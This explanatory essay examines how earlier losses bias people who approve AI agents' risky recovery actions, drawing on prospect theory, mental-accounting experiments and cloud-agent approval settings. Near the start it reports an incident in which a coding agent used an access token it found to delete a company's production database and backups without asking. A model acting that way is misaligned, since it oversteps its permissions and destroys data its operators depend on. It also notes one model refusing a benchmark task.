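# How prior losses affect the approval of risky recovery actions

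## What is being decided when someone approves a recovery action?

A recovery action is a step meant to undo or limit damage after something has gone wrong. Engineers at companies that run online services routinely return software to an earlier version, reload data from a backup, or try to repair a damaged system while it runs. AI systems now propose some of these steps and can carry some of them out, but a person, called the approver, often still has to agree first.

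Research on decisions after losses gives some reason to question how well approvers choose. People who are behind sometimes favour a gamble that could recover their losses, which psychologists call the break-even effect. People who have put money or effort into a failing project often put in more, which is called escalation of commitment. The evidence for both comes mostly from gambling, investment and project experiments, and it may not apply to the same extent when someone is deciding whether to approve an AI system's plan.

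Two situations matter here. In the first, a service is down or data is missing, and an operator must approve or refuse an AI system's proposed fix while customers wait. PocketOS, a Texas company that makes software for car-rental businesses, lost data in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, says in The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* that a coding agent met a credential mismatch during a routine task, found an access token elsewhere in the system, and used it to delete the production database and all the backups without asking anyone. The company first restored a partial backup, which left large gaps. According to Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company*, it recovered its data two days later. Although no one was asked to approve the deletion, people had to decide what to do afterwards. During those two days, they would have had to weigh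 any risky repair against a loss that looked permanent but turned out not to be.

In the second situation, a plan is partly carried out, has cost more than expected, and needs approval to continue. An AI system might be halfway through moving a company's customer records to a new database when the engineers' time runs out. There may be no emergency, but the approver has to decide whether to allow more time to finish the move.

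### Expected value and variance

Suppose a faulty software release has damaged a shop's order database. The engineers begin with a rollback, restoring the previous version of the software. This stops further damage but does not repair the records.

The shop has two options for recovering the records. It can restore a six-hour-old backup and lose six hours of orders for certain. Or it can attempt a repair in place, using a script proposed by the AI system to rewrite the damaged records in the live database. If the script works, the shop loses no orders. If it fails, it also spoils the recent backup, and the shop must restore a day-old copy and lose 24 hours of orders.

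The expected value of an action is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability:

EV = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …

Suppose the repair has a 70% chance of working. Its expected value is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (−24) = −7.2 hours of orders. The restore's expected value is −6, so it is the better choice on this measure.

Variance measures how far apart the possible results lie. It is the average squared distance from the expected value:

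Var = p₁(x₁ − EV)² + p₂(x₂ − EV)² + …

The repair is a high-variance action, with a variance of 0.7 × 7.2² + 0.3 × 16.8², or about 121. The square root of the variance, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret because it is in hours, and here it is about 11 hours. The restore has only one possible result in this example, so its variance is zero.

A high-variance option can be the right choice. If the repair had an 80% chance of success, its expected value would be −4.8, which is better than the restore's, although its possible results would still be far apart. At 75%, the two options have equal expected value. But because only the repair can cancel the loss in full, an approver might also favor it at 70%, and might not notice that the restore then has the better expected value.

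Expected value does not settle every decision either. A small shop that could not survive losing a day of orders can reasonably refuse a repair with an 80% chance of success. A shop that would lose its largest customer after any lost orders can reasonably try the repair at somewhat less than 75%, because restoring would lose that customer as well as six hours of orders. Both decisions are still based on future results, including some that a count of lost orders leaves out.

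### Sunk cost and the forward-looking standard

A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no present choice can recover. In the migration of customer records, again with invented figures, the engineers planned to spend 40 hours. They have spent 70, and half the records have moved. Finishing will take an estimated 50 more hours, and the new database will save 45 hours of maintenance. Stopping now means moving the first half back, which takes 10 hours.

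Continuing yields 45 − 50 = −5 hours, and stopping yields −10 because the records would have to be moved back. Neither figure includes the 70 hours already spent. The approver should therefore continue, even though the project as a whole has been a net loss. If moving the records back took only 2 hours, stopping would be better.

The standard for judging an approval is to compare only the future results of the available options. Past losses count only if they affect those results or help predict them.

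Both exceptions are common in practice, and both apply to the migration. The work already done has changed the options, since declining to start would have required no work and stopping now requires 10 hours. The overrun is also evidence about the forecast, because the first half of the job was supposed to take 20 hours and took 70. If the second half is likely to take 70 as well, continuing yields −25 and the approver should stop. Both exceptions can also apply in an outage. A failed first repair may have used up the only clean backup or shown that the diagnosis was wrong, and five hours of downtime may have brought the company within an hour of a contractual penalty.

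A risky approval after a loss does not by itself show that the loss distorted the approver's judgement. To show that, a researcher has to give two groups the same options with the same odds and vary only their prior losses. Incident records seldom allow this comparison, because a bad outage tends to change the options as well as the approvers' state of mind.

### Approving more often, approving riskier actions, and continuing

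A loss might affect an approver in three ways that are easy to confuse. The first is that they approve more often, for example accepting nine proposals in ten after an outage but seven in ten on a quiet day. This adds hardly any risk if the extra approvals are all for routine restarts. The second is that they choose a much riskier action, such as a repair in place instead of a restore, even though they still approve only one action. The third is that they continue the current plan, such as letting a migration run on. This could be the cautious choice, since stopping halfway may be riskier if nobody has tested the rollback.

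| Possible effect of a loss | What a researcher would count | Evidence that measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Approving more often | Share of proposals that receive a yes | Experiments on accepting advice from algorithms and AI systems |
| Approving riskier actions | Spread of results in the chosen option, at known odds | Gambling and investment experiments |
| Continuing the same plan | Further money or effort committed after bad news | Project experiments on escalation |

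A result in one row is weak evidence for the other rows. A gambler chooses a bet, usually without having to accept or refuse someone else's proposal. Experiments on project decisions often don't give participants the odds of success, so a decision to continue could reflect a taste for risk, an optimistic forecast, or reluctance to admit a mistake.

### Where human approval sits in 2026

Cloud providers have begun to sell AI agents that investigate incidents and propose or execute fixes. Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes a review mode for its Azure SRE Agent, in which the agent investigates, identifies a fix and shows an administrator Approve and Deny buttons. In Microsoft's sample prompt, the agent proposes restarting a slow web application and warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. The prompt doesn't include the probability that the restart will work or any alternative to it, so the approver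 has to do most of the work of comparing options unaided.

A setting determines whether anyone has to approve the agent's actions. Microsoft recommends review mode for production incidents, yet incident response plans now default to autonomous mode, in which the agent acts and reports afterwards. An earlier copy of Microsoft's *Run modes* listed review mode as the default for those plans. Microsoft also advises customers to watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, then switch to autonomous mode wherever they always approve. Customers who follow this advice are using their approval rate as a measure of trust in the agent. If a run of bad incidents made people approve more readily, the same advice would lead them to let more actions run without approval, though this is an inference and Microsoft reports no data on it.

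Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has moved in the same direction in steps. According to *What's new* (2026), the change log for AWS's DevOps Agent, the agent began presenting proposed fixes inside the investigation on 27 July, for an operator to review and refine. On 25 August AWS let the agent make changes too. This function is off by default, and AWS logs each approval under the name of the operator who gave it. In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, Takayama (2026) tested it on a demonstration fault. The agent asked for permission to add a missing network route, Takayama approved, and the application recovered. Operator approval is not enough for every action, however. The agent would not change a firewall rule, because that operation was not on AWS's supported list, and the AWS guide that Takayama quotes rules out deleting resources even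 with approval. AWS's developer blog demonstrates another arrangement, in which a second AI tool turns the agent's plan into a code change, and approving that change is the only human step before deployment.

*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a research system for security teams that sorts actions by how easily someone can reverse them. The system gathers evidence automatically and carries out reversible containment, such as quarantining an inbox, once a second agent has checked the reasoning. Other commands wait until an analyst clicks an approval button. Under such a design, the approver sees fewer proposals, but presumably a larger share of them are hard to undo.

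Engineers seem to want human approval of recovery actions. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) surveyed developers about the AI tools they would like, and 101 of them answered on infrastructure and operations. About 41% wanted help at the start of an incident with finding the affected services and the changes that might have caused the fault. Respondents did not want an AI system to carry out recovery actions in production without explicit oversight, and they ruled out autonomous rollbacks. The survey recorded stated preferences, so we can't infer from it how carefully the same people read a proposal during an outage.

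### What AI systems contribute to a recovery decision

In one field study, AI agents made recommendations but people made every decision. D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, followed eight on-call engineers at an online data reporting service for 17 weeks and 232 incident tickets. When a ticket arrived, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 searched earlier tickets, logs and runbooks, which are documents that list the steps for diagnosing and fixing known faults. It then posted an assessment with recommended actions, typically within 36 seconds. The engineers chose and carried out the fix. In the second phase, after they closed the ticket, another agent compared the assessment with what they had done and suggested edits to the runbook, which the engineers reviewed. One suggestion pointed to a log file that did not exist in that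 context, and a reviewer rejected it.

D'Antonio and Xie report that incidents took less time to resolve, but their weekly figures are uneven. The average resolution time for automatic alarms fell from almost 13 days in the third week to less than one in the eighth, then rose again to eight days or more for two weeks in the second phase. The study had no control group. They also observed that engineers who saw the same suggestions tended to choose similar fixes, which would mean less variance between operators, but they did not measure this. They did not vary the engineers' earlier losses or record how often the engineers accepted risky advice, so the study describes approvers' working conditions but does not test their biases.

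In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the quality of recovery plans directly. They built ten cloud servers, broke into each one, and gave 23 AI models the security alerts and a read-only copy of the disk. Each model had to work out what had happened and write a plan to fix it. Three AI judges scored the reports on 280 checkpoints, and their scores agreed closely with a human expert's on a sample. Nobody executed the plans, and no human approver took part.

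All 23 models were better at finding damage than at planning its repair. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, with 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning, averaged over nine servers because it refused to work on the tenth. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% and 36.0%. No model found and fixed everything on any server. Plans usually began with sound steps, such as stopping a malicious process or deleting a file, but they tended to omit changing leaked passwords, blocking the attacker's outgoing connection, and checking that the service still worked. Written routines from experienced responders helped a good deal in some cases, raising GPT-5.4's planning score on one server from 26% to 83%, but made some other results worse.

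An approver who reads such a plan sees correct steps but can't easily tell which steps are missing. The approver is therefore likely to overestimate the chance of full recovery, and even a modest error can change which choice is right. In the shop's case, repairing in place was the right choice if the chance of full recovery was 80%, but the wrong one if it was 70%.

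## Why is a chance to get back to zero so attractive?

An approver can know the exact odds of a repair and still choose the worse option. The choice depends a lot on the approver's reference point, the state against which they measure gains and losses. The same partial recovery looks like a loss to an approver who compares it with the state before the incident and a gain to one who compares it with the current damage. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, people usually accept more risk when choosing between losses than when choosing between gains.

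### The value function

Decision analysts usually describe the result of a bet as total wealth. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) thought this psychologically unrealistic. Someone who bets $20 on a coin toss thinks about winning or losing $20, and hardly at all about what they will own afterwards. Each extra dollar adds less satisfaction than the one before, so a gain of $800 feels more than 80% as good as a gain of $1,000. A person who feels this way prefers a sure $800 to an 80% chance of $1,000, although both have the same expected value.

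Tversky and Kahneman put numbers on these feelings in 1992. Their value function gives the felt value v of a result x, measured from the reference point:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

Because the exponent is below 1, each further unit of gain or loss counts for less than the last. The factor of 2.25 makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as an equal gain, an effect psychologists call loss aversion.

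The bend in the curve makes gambling more attractive when people face losses. A loss of $800 feels about 82% as bad as a loss of $1,000, since 0.8^0.88 is about 0.82. If people weigh the outcome by its stated probability, an 80% chance of losing $1,000 feels only 80% as bad as losing it for certain, so they should prefer that gamble to a sure loss of $800. In the full theory, people also give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones, but the examples below use the stated odds.

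### Ten hours of missing data

Suppose a fault has destroyed ten hours of a company's data. A restore would certainly recover five of them. An AI system proposes an in-place repair that would recover all ten with probability p, but would destroy two more hours if it failed. On expected value, the repair is better when p is above 7/12, or about 0.58, whatever reference point the approver uses. Under the value function, the threshold changes with the reference point.

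| Approver counts from | Restore | Repair works | Repair fails | Prefers the repair when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state before the incident | −5 | 0 | −12 | 0.54 |
| The present state | +5 | +10 | −2 | 0.70 |

In the first row, the restore is worth −2.25 × 5^0.88, or −9.27. A failed repair is worth −20.04 and a successful one zero. If p is the probability that the repair succeeds, the approver prefers the repair when 20.04 × (1 − p) is less than 9.27, which happens once p passes 0.54. In the second row, the restore is worth 4.12, a successful repair 7.59 and a failed one −4.14, so p has to reach 0.70 before the approver prefers the repair.

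When the repair's chance of success is between 54% and 58%, then, an approver who counts from before the incident chooses it even though the restore is better on average. The mistake is small. At 55%, the repair leaves an average of 5.4 hours of data missing, against five after the restore, a difference of 24 minutes. An approver who has accepted the loss and counts from the present state can make a larger mistake by being too cautious. At 65%, the repair would recover an average of 5.8 hours, against five for the restore, so refusing it gives up 48 minutes of data.

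Loss aversion doesn't affect the threshold in the first row, because every result there is a loss or zero and the 2.25 cancels out. Only the bend in the curve lowers the threshold, by about four percentage points. An approver could easily misjudge the odds by more than that.

The curve gives some special weight to zero because it is steepest there. The first missing hour subtracts 2.25 units of value and the twelfth only 1.48, so recovering the last missing hour, which returns the loss to zero, brings the most relief. If the repair could bring back at most eight of the ten hours, it would need a 70% chance of success to break even on expected value, but an approver counting from before the incident would accept it at 68%. This distortion is half as large as before and still favours risk, but experiments with real losses found something different.

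### Thaler and Johnson's gambles

Thaler and Johnson (1990), in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, studied how people combine a past result with a new choice. One example is a manager whose division has lost $10 million. Suppose the manager is considering a project that could earn $10 million or lose $2 million. The manager can judge the project by those figures alone, or add the earlier loss and see the possible outcomes as zero or minus $12 million. A manager who looked only at future results would decide the same way under either description.

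In their experiments, people who had just won or lost money chose whether to take a further risk, with real money at stake. Richard Thaler described three of the choices in his 1999 review *Mental Accounting Matters*. The table compares the share of participants who took the risk with the value function's predictions, which depend on whether a person measures gains and losses from the start of the session or from the present.

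| Earlier result | Choice | Prediction, counting from the start | Prediction, counting from the present | Share taking the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Won $30 | Even chance of winning or losing $9, or nothing | Refuse | Refuse | 70% |
| Lost $30 | Even chance of winning or losing $9, or nothing | Accept, narrowly | Refuse | 40% |
| Lost $30 | One-in-three chance of $30, or a sure $10 | Accept | Refuse | 60% |

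*Risk aversion, gambling with the house's money, and playing long shots* (2009), a blog post for traders about the same experiments, gives 77% for the first choice and about 70% for the last. The order is the same in both accounts.

Neither reference point lets the value function explain all three results. With either one, it fails to predict the house-money effect, which is a greater willingness to take risks after a gain. A $30 loss made people more cautious, and most refused a bet that could win back only $9. Most took a risk only when it could return them to zero, which is the break-even effect.

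However, the difference between 40% and 60% may not come entirely from the chance to break even. Someone who took the $9 bet could end up $39 down, whereas the one-in-three gamble could not add to the loss. Thaler and Johnson also thought the size of the extra stake mattered. In a passage that the blog post quotes, they compare two ways for a racegoer to win back $30: betting another $30 at even odds, or betting $2 at 15 to 1. The second is more attractive because it risks much less. A repair in place that can spoil a good backup is closer to the $30 bet. The experiments are therefore better evidence about recovery attempts that risk little than about dangerous ones.

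### The quasi-hedonic editing rule

Thaler and Johnson explained the pattern with a rule for how people combine results before judging them. In their account, people do roughly the following:

1. After a gain, they subtract any later loss from it. Until the gain runs out, a loss feels like a smaller gain and hurts less.
2. They count a further gain separately, so that they enjoy it in full.
3. After a loss, they count a further loss separately too. It does not blend into the first one, and it hurts more than it would have on an ordinary day.
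4. If a result could cancel the earlier loss, they add the two together and see a return to zero.

"Hedonic" refers to combining results in whatever way feels best. A person who did this perfectly would merge losses, because on the value function one loss of $39 feels less bad than a loss of $30 followed by a separate loss of $9. People do not seem to merge losses this way, which is why the rule is only "quasi-hedonic".

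For the missing data, the rule predicts that approvers will accept a complete repair too readily and a partial one too reluctantly. If the repair could bring back all ten hours, the approver would measure gains and losses from the state before the incident and accept it at a 54% chance of success, although it needs 58% to be worth attempting. If it could bring back only eight, the approver would measure from the present state and refuse it until its chance of success reached 80%, although 70% would be enough. This prediction extends a pattern from small gambles to recovery decisions. An experiment could test it by giving approvers both kinds of repair at the same odds.

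The rule is less helpful for predicting when people will add results together. Kamleitner and Kirchler (2006), in *Personal loan users mental integration of payment and consumption*, considered the rule as one explanation of how borrowers connect their repayments with the things they bought, but could not predict whether borrowers would spontaneously think about single payments and purchases or about totals. Approvers may vary in the same way. One might read "recovers ten hours" as a gain of ten hours, and another as a return to normal.

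An approver might also use the safe option itself as the reference point, as Mellers and Yin (2023) proposed in *Reference Point Theory* for choices between a sure result and a gamble. In the example, the approver would start from the restore's result, five missing hours, and see the repair as a chance to gain five hours or lose seven. With Tversky and Kahneman's figures, that approver would want a 75% chance of success. But Mellers and Yin do not assume that losses always weigh more than gains. They propose that a person's feelings about the sure result predict whether they are more sensitive to losses or to gains, and that optimism about the gamble also matters. An approver who hated losing five hours might care more about gains than losses, and accept the repair at a lower chance of success than expected value justifies. They would then be drawn to the repair because they disliked the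 restore, without comparing either option to the state before the incident.

### Lost data and lost time

Whether a recovery action can get anyone back to zero depends on the kind of loss. Missing data may still be recoverable, so it resembles what investors call a paper loss, one that can still change. Downtime that has already happened can't be undone. PocketOS eventually got its data back, but it had already spent two days with an incomplete backup.

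Suppose a service has been down for five hours. One fix will certainly take two more hours. Another will take half an hour if it works and five hours if it doesn't. The risky fix needs a 67% chance of success to match the certain one on expected downtime. An approver who counts only the downtime still to come would accept it at 64%, because all the possible results are losses and the shape of the curve makes a gamble more attractive. An approver who adds the five hours already lost would want 66%. The curve is flatter and nearly straight that far from zero, so this approver decides almost entirely on expected downtime.

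The earlier downtime therefore makes this approver slightly more careful. Thaler and Johnson found a stronger effect in the same direction, with participants becoming more cautious after a loss when the gamble could not restore their starting point. A long outage alone is unlikely to make people approve risky fixes, but a large, recoverable loss of data might. The two kinds of loss often occur together, and an approver who considers them separately could still see a chance to get the data loss back to zero. This is inferred from gambling experiments and the shape of the curve. Someone studying approvals would need to record the two kinds of loss separately, because an average over all bad incidents could hide opposite effects.

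### Losing or running out of time

Kahneman and Tversky's original example of people chasing losses came from the racetrack. Several older studies found that bets on long shots, horses with little chance of winning but a large payout, rose towards the end of the day, when most bettors are behind. Kahneman and Tversky suggested in 1979 that people who have not adapted to their losses seek risk.

In *Are Longshots Only for Losers*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2016) doubted that losses were the reason. The racetrack records did not show which bettors were ahead or behind, so the researchers built a game that did. In their first experiment, 140 students played eight rounds for points. In each round, they chose between an even chance of winning or losing one point and a long shot with a 10% chance of winning nine points and a 90% chance of losing one. Both options had an expected value of zero.

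Students were 19 percentage points more likely to pick the long shot in the last round than in earlier rounds. A gradual rise over the whole game accounted for part of this, but 11 points remained. Going into the last round, 77 students were behind and 63 were ahead, and both groups shifted toward the long shot. Two more experiments, one with money and real racing odds, gave largely the same result. People seemed to want to finish with a big risk whether they were ahead or behind.

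In the earlier rounds, students who were behind did choose the long shot more often than those who were ahead. But someone who picks the long shot in the first round has a 90% chance of being behind in the second, so a liking for long shots can cause losses as well as result from them. The racetrack pattern may not be stable either. As McKenzie and colleagues note, Snowberg and Wolfers examined 678,729 American races from 1992 to 2001 and found only a small rise in the last race, which could have been due to chance.

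The experiment used small stakes, and both options were equally good on average, so the students could expect to lose nothing by preferring the riskier one. The result still matters for incidents, because a repair in place may be the last thing anyone can try before a deadline, and an approver may choose it for that reason. To find out whether the loss matters, a researcher would have to compare final attempts after a large loss with final attempts after a small loss or none.

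### When a threshold makes variance worth buying

Some approvers who gamble after a loss are right to do so. Suppose each further hour of downtime for the service that has been down for five hours costs the company $5,000, and its contract imposes a $50,000 penalty if the outage lasts longer than six hours. The safe fix takes two more hours, so it costs $60,000 including the penalty. The risky fix has a 40% chance of finishing in half an hour, which would cost $2,500 and avoid the penalty. Otherwise it takes five hours and costs $75,000 including the penalty. Its expected cost is $46,000, which is $14,000 less than the cost of the safe fix.

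The risky fix is cheaper even though it leads to more downtime on average (3.2 hours instead of two), because it gives the company a chance to finish before the penalty begins. An observer who recorded only the length of the outage would see an approver taking a bad gamble after five hours of losses, and could easily mistake this for the break-even effect.

Changing the penalty would separate the two explanations. Without it, the safe fix costs $10,000 and the risky one $16,000, so an approver responding to the contract should switch to the safe fix. They should also switch once the outage has passed six hours, because the penalty is then unavoidable. In a case of missing data, a researcher could set the threshold for a fine above zero. If the company pays a fine only when more than three hours of data are permanently lost, an approver concerned about the fine should value a repair that leaves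 two hours missing almost as much as one that leaves none. An approver who wants to break even should have a much stronger preference for the complete repair.

Some targets are not thresholds of this kind. An engineering team may aim for a certain amount of uptime each month but lose little if it falls short. An approver who takes a poor gamble to meet such a target is treating it as a reference point. Lambrecht (2023), in *More skill, less bias*, suggests that professional poker players may similarly decide when to stop based on an income target they set at the start. Such a player would keep playing while behind, and would look like someone trying to recover a loss.

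### Gambling for resurrection

An approver may also gain personally from a gamble that harms the organisation. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. The standard example is a bank close to failure, whose owners keep the profit if a risky loan pays off, while depositors or the state bear most of the loss if it fails.

Suppose the approver in the data example expects to be dismissed unless all ten hours come back. The restore would guarantee dismissal, while a repair with a 20% chance of success would give the approver a 20% chance of keeping the job. The repair would also leave the company missing an average of 9.6 hours of data, instead of five with the restore. If the approver cares only about the job, they should accept the repair at any chance of success above zero. They don't need a distorted view of losses to make this choice, because the company bears the extra damage.

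Making failure worse would help distinguish this approver from one who wants to break even. If a failed repair destroyed 20 more hours of data instead of two, an approver who measures losses from before the incident would demand a 79% chance of success, close to the 83% that expected value requires. An approver trying to save their job would be as willing to approve the repair as before. Another test would keep the data loss and odds the same but promise some approvers that they would keep their jobs whatever happened. This should stop gambling for resurrection but not the break-even effect. Bringing in a new approver would be a poorer test, because a newcomer may also measure losses from a different reference point.

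Lambrecht mentions Nick Leeson, who lost Barings more than $1 billion, and Jérôme Kerviel, who lost Société Générale nearly $6 billion, as extreme cases of people who kept taking risks after large losses. A trader in that position wants to get back to zero and may also expect to lose his job if he fails. Either motive could lead him to keep taking risks, so these cases don't show which explanation is correct.

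Poker gives better evidence on this point, since players generally bear their own losses. According to *Poker Player Behavior After Big Wins and Big Losses*, experienced players typically became less cautious after losing a big pot, apparently hoping to win the money back. Staying in the game may sometimes be reasonable, since, as Lambrecht points out, a player who has just lost to a weak opponent can expect to do well against them if they keep playing.

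To avoid this problem, Lambrecht studied short two-player tournaments on the PokerStars website, where players paid a fixed fee and each match started afresh. Among the 200 most frequent players in each of three sets of matches, he identified "chasers", who were less likely to stop when they were behind. Chasers were more skilled than the other players and earned more overall, but their profits fell by about half while they were chasing losses. Their skill evidently did not protect them, and they had no employer to absorb the cost. However, Lambrecht measured whether players went on to another match, not whether they played it more riskily. An approver, for example, can continue with a recovery for hours while choosing the safest available action at every step.

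## When do losses make people take more risk, and when less?

Researchers have found that some people take more risk after a loss and others take less, even within one occupation. In *Closing a Mental Account*, Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2021) tried to work out when each response occurs, citing two studies of futures traders. Coval and Shumway (2005) found that traders who had lost money in the morning took more risk in the afternoon, while those who had made money took less. Frino, Grant and Johnstone (2008) found the opposite in a similar setting.

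The value function predicts that people take more risk after a loss, as in the first study, but Thaler and Johnson's editing rule often predicts that they take less, as in the second. To predict what an approver will do after a loss, we need to know which effect is stronger in that situation.

Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, argued that people take more risk after a paper loss, one that is still open, and less after a realised loss. This difference is the realisation effect. He counted a paper loss as realised once money had moved from one account to another.

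### Handing back the money

Imas's participants bet on the roll of a die. Each began with an envelope of cash and could bet up to $2 in each of four rounds. They received a lucky number from one to six, chose a stake, and watched the experimenter roll. If their number came up, they received seven times the stake; otherwise they lost it. Each dollar bet returned about $1.17 on average, so someone who cared only about expected value would have bet the full $2 every time.

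After the third round, anyone in one group who had lost money took that amount out of the envelope and handed it to the experimenter. Participants in the other group learned their balance but left the cash in the envelope. Everyone then made a final bet.

Imas compared the 53 people who had lost all three rounds. Those with a paper loss raised their last bet by 23 cents on average, while those who had handed over the money cut theirs by 15 cents. The 38-cent gap was statistically significant and large for a bet capped at $2. The design also avoids a problem with racetrack data, where a liking for long shots can cause the losses, because both groups had lost in the same game and knew how much they had lost.

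Imas then ran the experiment online. Participants couldn't hand over cash, so they typed the word "closed" to move their losses into a different account, and the pattern was the same. *A Clean Slate* (Zhang, Imas and Clark, 2024) reports that in all four of Imas's experiments, the participants, who were students or recruited online, took more risk after paper losses and less after realised ones.

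### Why closing an account might matter

The explanation is mental accounting, the habit of mentally sorting money into separate accounts by source or purpose. People judge results within one account together and results in different accounts separately. A gambler, for example, might treat a night at the casino as one account. While the account is open, a win can still cancel an earlier loss, so the gambler measures results from the amount they arrived with. Paying the loss closes the account, and the gambler measures the next bet from what they have left. In the example of the missing data, keeping the account open means measuring from the state before the incident, while closing it means measuring from the present state.

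Merkle and colleagues turned this idea into a model, adapting earlier work by Barberis, Huang and Santos. Losses weigh λ times as much as ordinary gains. If the account is open and in the red, however, gains also count at the higher rate λ until they have cancelled the loss, and at the ordinary rate after that. With λ at 2.25, as in Tversky and Kahneman's value function, a €1 bet on Imas's die has these values:

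Loss already paid: 1/6 × 6 − 5/6 × 2.25 = −0.875

Loss still open: 1/6 × 6 × 2.25 − 5/6 × 2.25 = +0.375

The second figure applies only if a win would not take the person above zero. Someone who is €3 down should therefore bet 50 cents, because a win would bring in exactly €3, while someone who has just paid the €3 should bet nothing.

In Merkle and colleagues' experiment, people bet nearly a euro on average in the first round, before they had lost anything, although under the model they had no reason to bet at all. The model predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

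An older market experiment also fits the idea. Investors tend to sell shares that have gained and keep those that have lost, which economists call the disposition effect. Weber and Camerer (1998) sold participants' shares automatically at the end of every period, and the effect became much weaker. Participants could have kept their losing shares by buying them back at once. A plausible reason they did so less is that the sale had closed the mental account.

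### What replicated

Merkle and colleagues repeated Imas's first experiment with 203 participants in Mannheim, using euros instead of dollars. They chose the sample size to give them at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

Among the 115 people who lost all three rounds, those with a paper loss raised their last bet by 4 cents, while those who had paid their losses cut theirs by 12. This 16-cent difference is in the same direction as Imas's original 38 cents, but it is less than half as large and not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Imas's estimate falls just outside the new study's 95% confidence interval of −4 to 34 cents. When Merkle and colleagues pooled the two sets of data, the difference was 24 cents and clearly significant.

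In the replication, the drop in risk-taking after a realised loss was close to the original figure, but the rise after a paper loss almost disappeared. Both groups ended up more cautious than in the first round, with average bets falling from 98 to 82 cents in the paper-loss group and from 90 to 68 cents in the realised-loss group. The replication is therefore poor evidence that a paper loss makes people bolder than they were to begin with, and somewhat better evidence that realising a loss makes them more careful. After realising a loss, people bet significantly less than they had before losing anything, whereas the model predicts that they would return to their starting attitude.

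One reason the first half failed may be that people with a paper loss didn't need to bet more to recover it. Before the last round, the paper group was down €2.67 on average. A win on a 45-cent bet would have recovered all of that, and they were already betting 78 cents. Merkle and colleagues make the more general point that a person betting on a long shot can try to break even without raising the stake. Similarly, an approver who already tends to accept risky repairs might show no change after a loss.

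Break-even seeking can't explain how winners behaved in the experiment, because they had nothing to win back. Of the 71 participants who were ahead after three rounds, those who kept their winnings on paper raised the last bet by 13 cents, while those who received the cash cut it by 9 cents (p = 0.03). Merkle and colleagues found a larger gap of 55 cents among 24 winners in Imas's data whom he had not analysed. The house-money effect is a more likely cause here. Of the 12 people whose winnings were small enough to lose in one bet, 11 bet no more than they had won.

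An open account thus seems to encourage risk whether the person is ahead or behind, so a higher bet partway through a session does not by itself show that the person is trying to recover a loss.

### When no cash changes hands

Recovery decisions rarely involve an envelope of cash, so it matters whether the effect depends on one. Merkle and colleagues repeated Imas's online study exactly and got the same result. But when they modestly changed how the instructions related the last round to the first three, it affected whether people who had "closed" their losses bet more or less. They concluded that an account may stay open in people's minds when the transfer is only a typed command. Stivers and colleagues (2020) used lottery tickets and found that participants chased their losses whether or not they had realised them.

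Zhang and colleagues tried a more lifelike procedure with 689 people who had gambled in the past year. Participants started with an imaginary $10 and made nine bets, each with a one-in-three chance of returning 2.5 times the stake. After the sixth bet, all were behind. Half then withdrew their remaining balance from one simulated gambling site and deposited it at another, while the rest saw their balance and kept betting at the same site.

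Among the 227 people without gambling problems, cashing out lowered the next bet by about seven percentage points of the balance, compared with only seeing a figure (confidence interval one to 13 points). The effect was smaller and not significant among people at risk of gambling problems and among those who already had them. A direct test of the difference between the groups was also not significant, so the groups may not differ.

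The answers to Zhang and colleagues' follow-up questions don't fit the mental-accounting explanation well. Participants who had cashed out were more likely to remember their balance correctly (66% against 37% of those who had not, among people without gambling problems), but those who remembered it correctly did not change their bets differently from the others. Those who had cashed out were also asked how many gambling sessions they felt they had played. Of 356 people, 112 described the two sessions that the theory predicts, split at the withdrawal. If closing an account restrains people, these 112 should have shown the strongest effect, but their bets changed no more than anyone else's. The theory may still be right, because the question came after all nine bets and the money was imaginary. But cashing out could have worked for a simpler reason, such as interrupting the betting.

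The broader claim that grouping results differently changes how much risk people take has firmer support. *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk Taking* retested myopic loss aversion, the finding that people take less risk when they look at results one at a time than when they look at several together. It used much larger samples than most earlier work and a version of the investment task that Imas adapted. The finding held in every condition, including those with longer horizons and compounding returns. However, this finding is about how often people look at results, not whether they have settled them.

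### Long shots and fixes that usually work

All of Imas's evidence comes from long shots, and so does most of the other laboratory evidence on the effect. Recovery actions are often the reverse, with a good chance of success and a small chance of serious damage. Statisticians describe this difference as skew. For an action with two possible results, the skewness depends only on the probability p of the better one:

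Skewness = (1 − 2p) / √(p(1 − p))

Skewness is positive when success is unlikely and negative when it is likely. Imas's die gamble, with a one-in-six chance of winning, has a skewness of about 1.8. The shop's repair in place, with a 70% chance of success, has a skewness of about −0.9. With an 80% chance, it would be −1.5.

Merkle and colleagues tested whether the realisation effect still occurs when the lottery has no positive skew. They recruited 304 more participants and changed only the lottery, keeping its average return the same. The table shows the results for people who were behind after three rounds.

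| Chance of winning | Return on a €1 bet | Skewness | People behind | Average bet in round three | Extra change in last bet after a paper loss, compared with a realised one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | €7.00 | 1.8 | 115 | €0.79 | 16 cents |
| 1 in 2 | €2.33 | 0 | 37 | €1.48 | 8 cents |
| 5 in 6 | €1.40 | −1.8 | 70 | €1.73 | 5 cents |

Neither of the new lotteries produced a significant effect, and the difference was practically zero for people who were ahead. The model predicts something like this. An open loss adds weight to winnings, up to the point of breaking even, so it matters most when winnings make up a large part of the bet's value. For a €1 bet on the long shot, average winnings are €1 and the average loss is 83 cents. In the lottery that people usually win, average winnings are 33 cents and the average loss is 17 cents, so the extra weight adds only a third as much to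 the bet's value.

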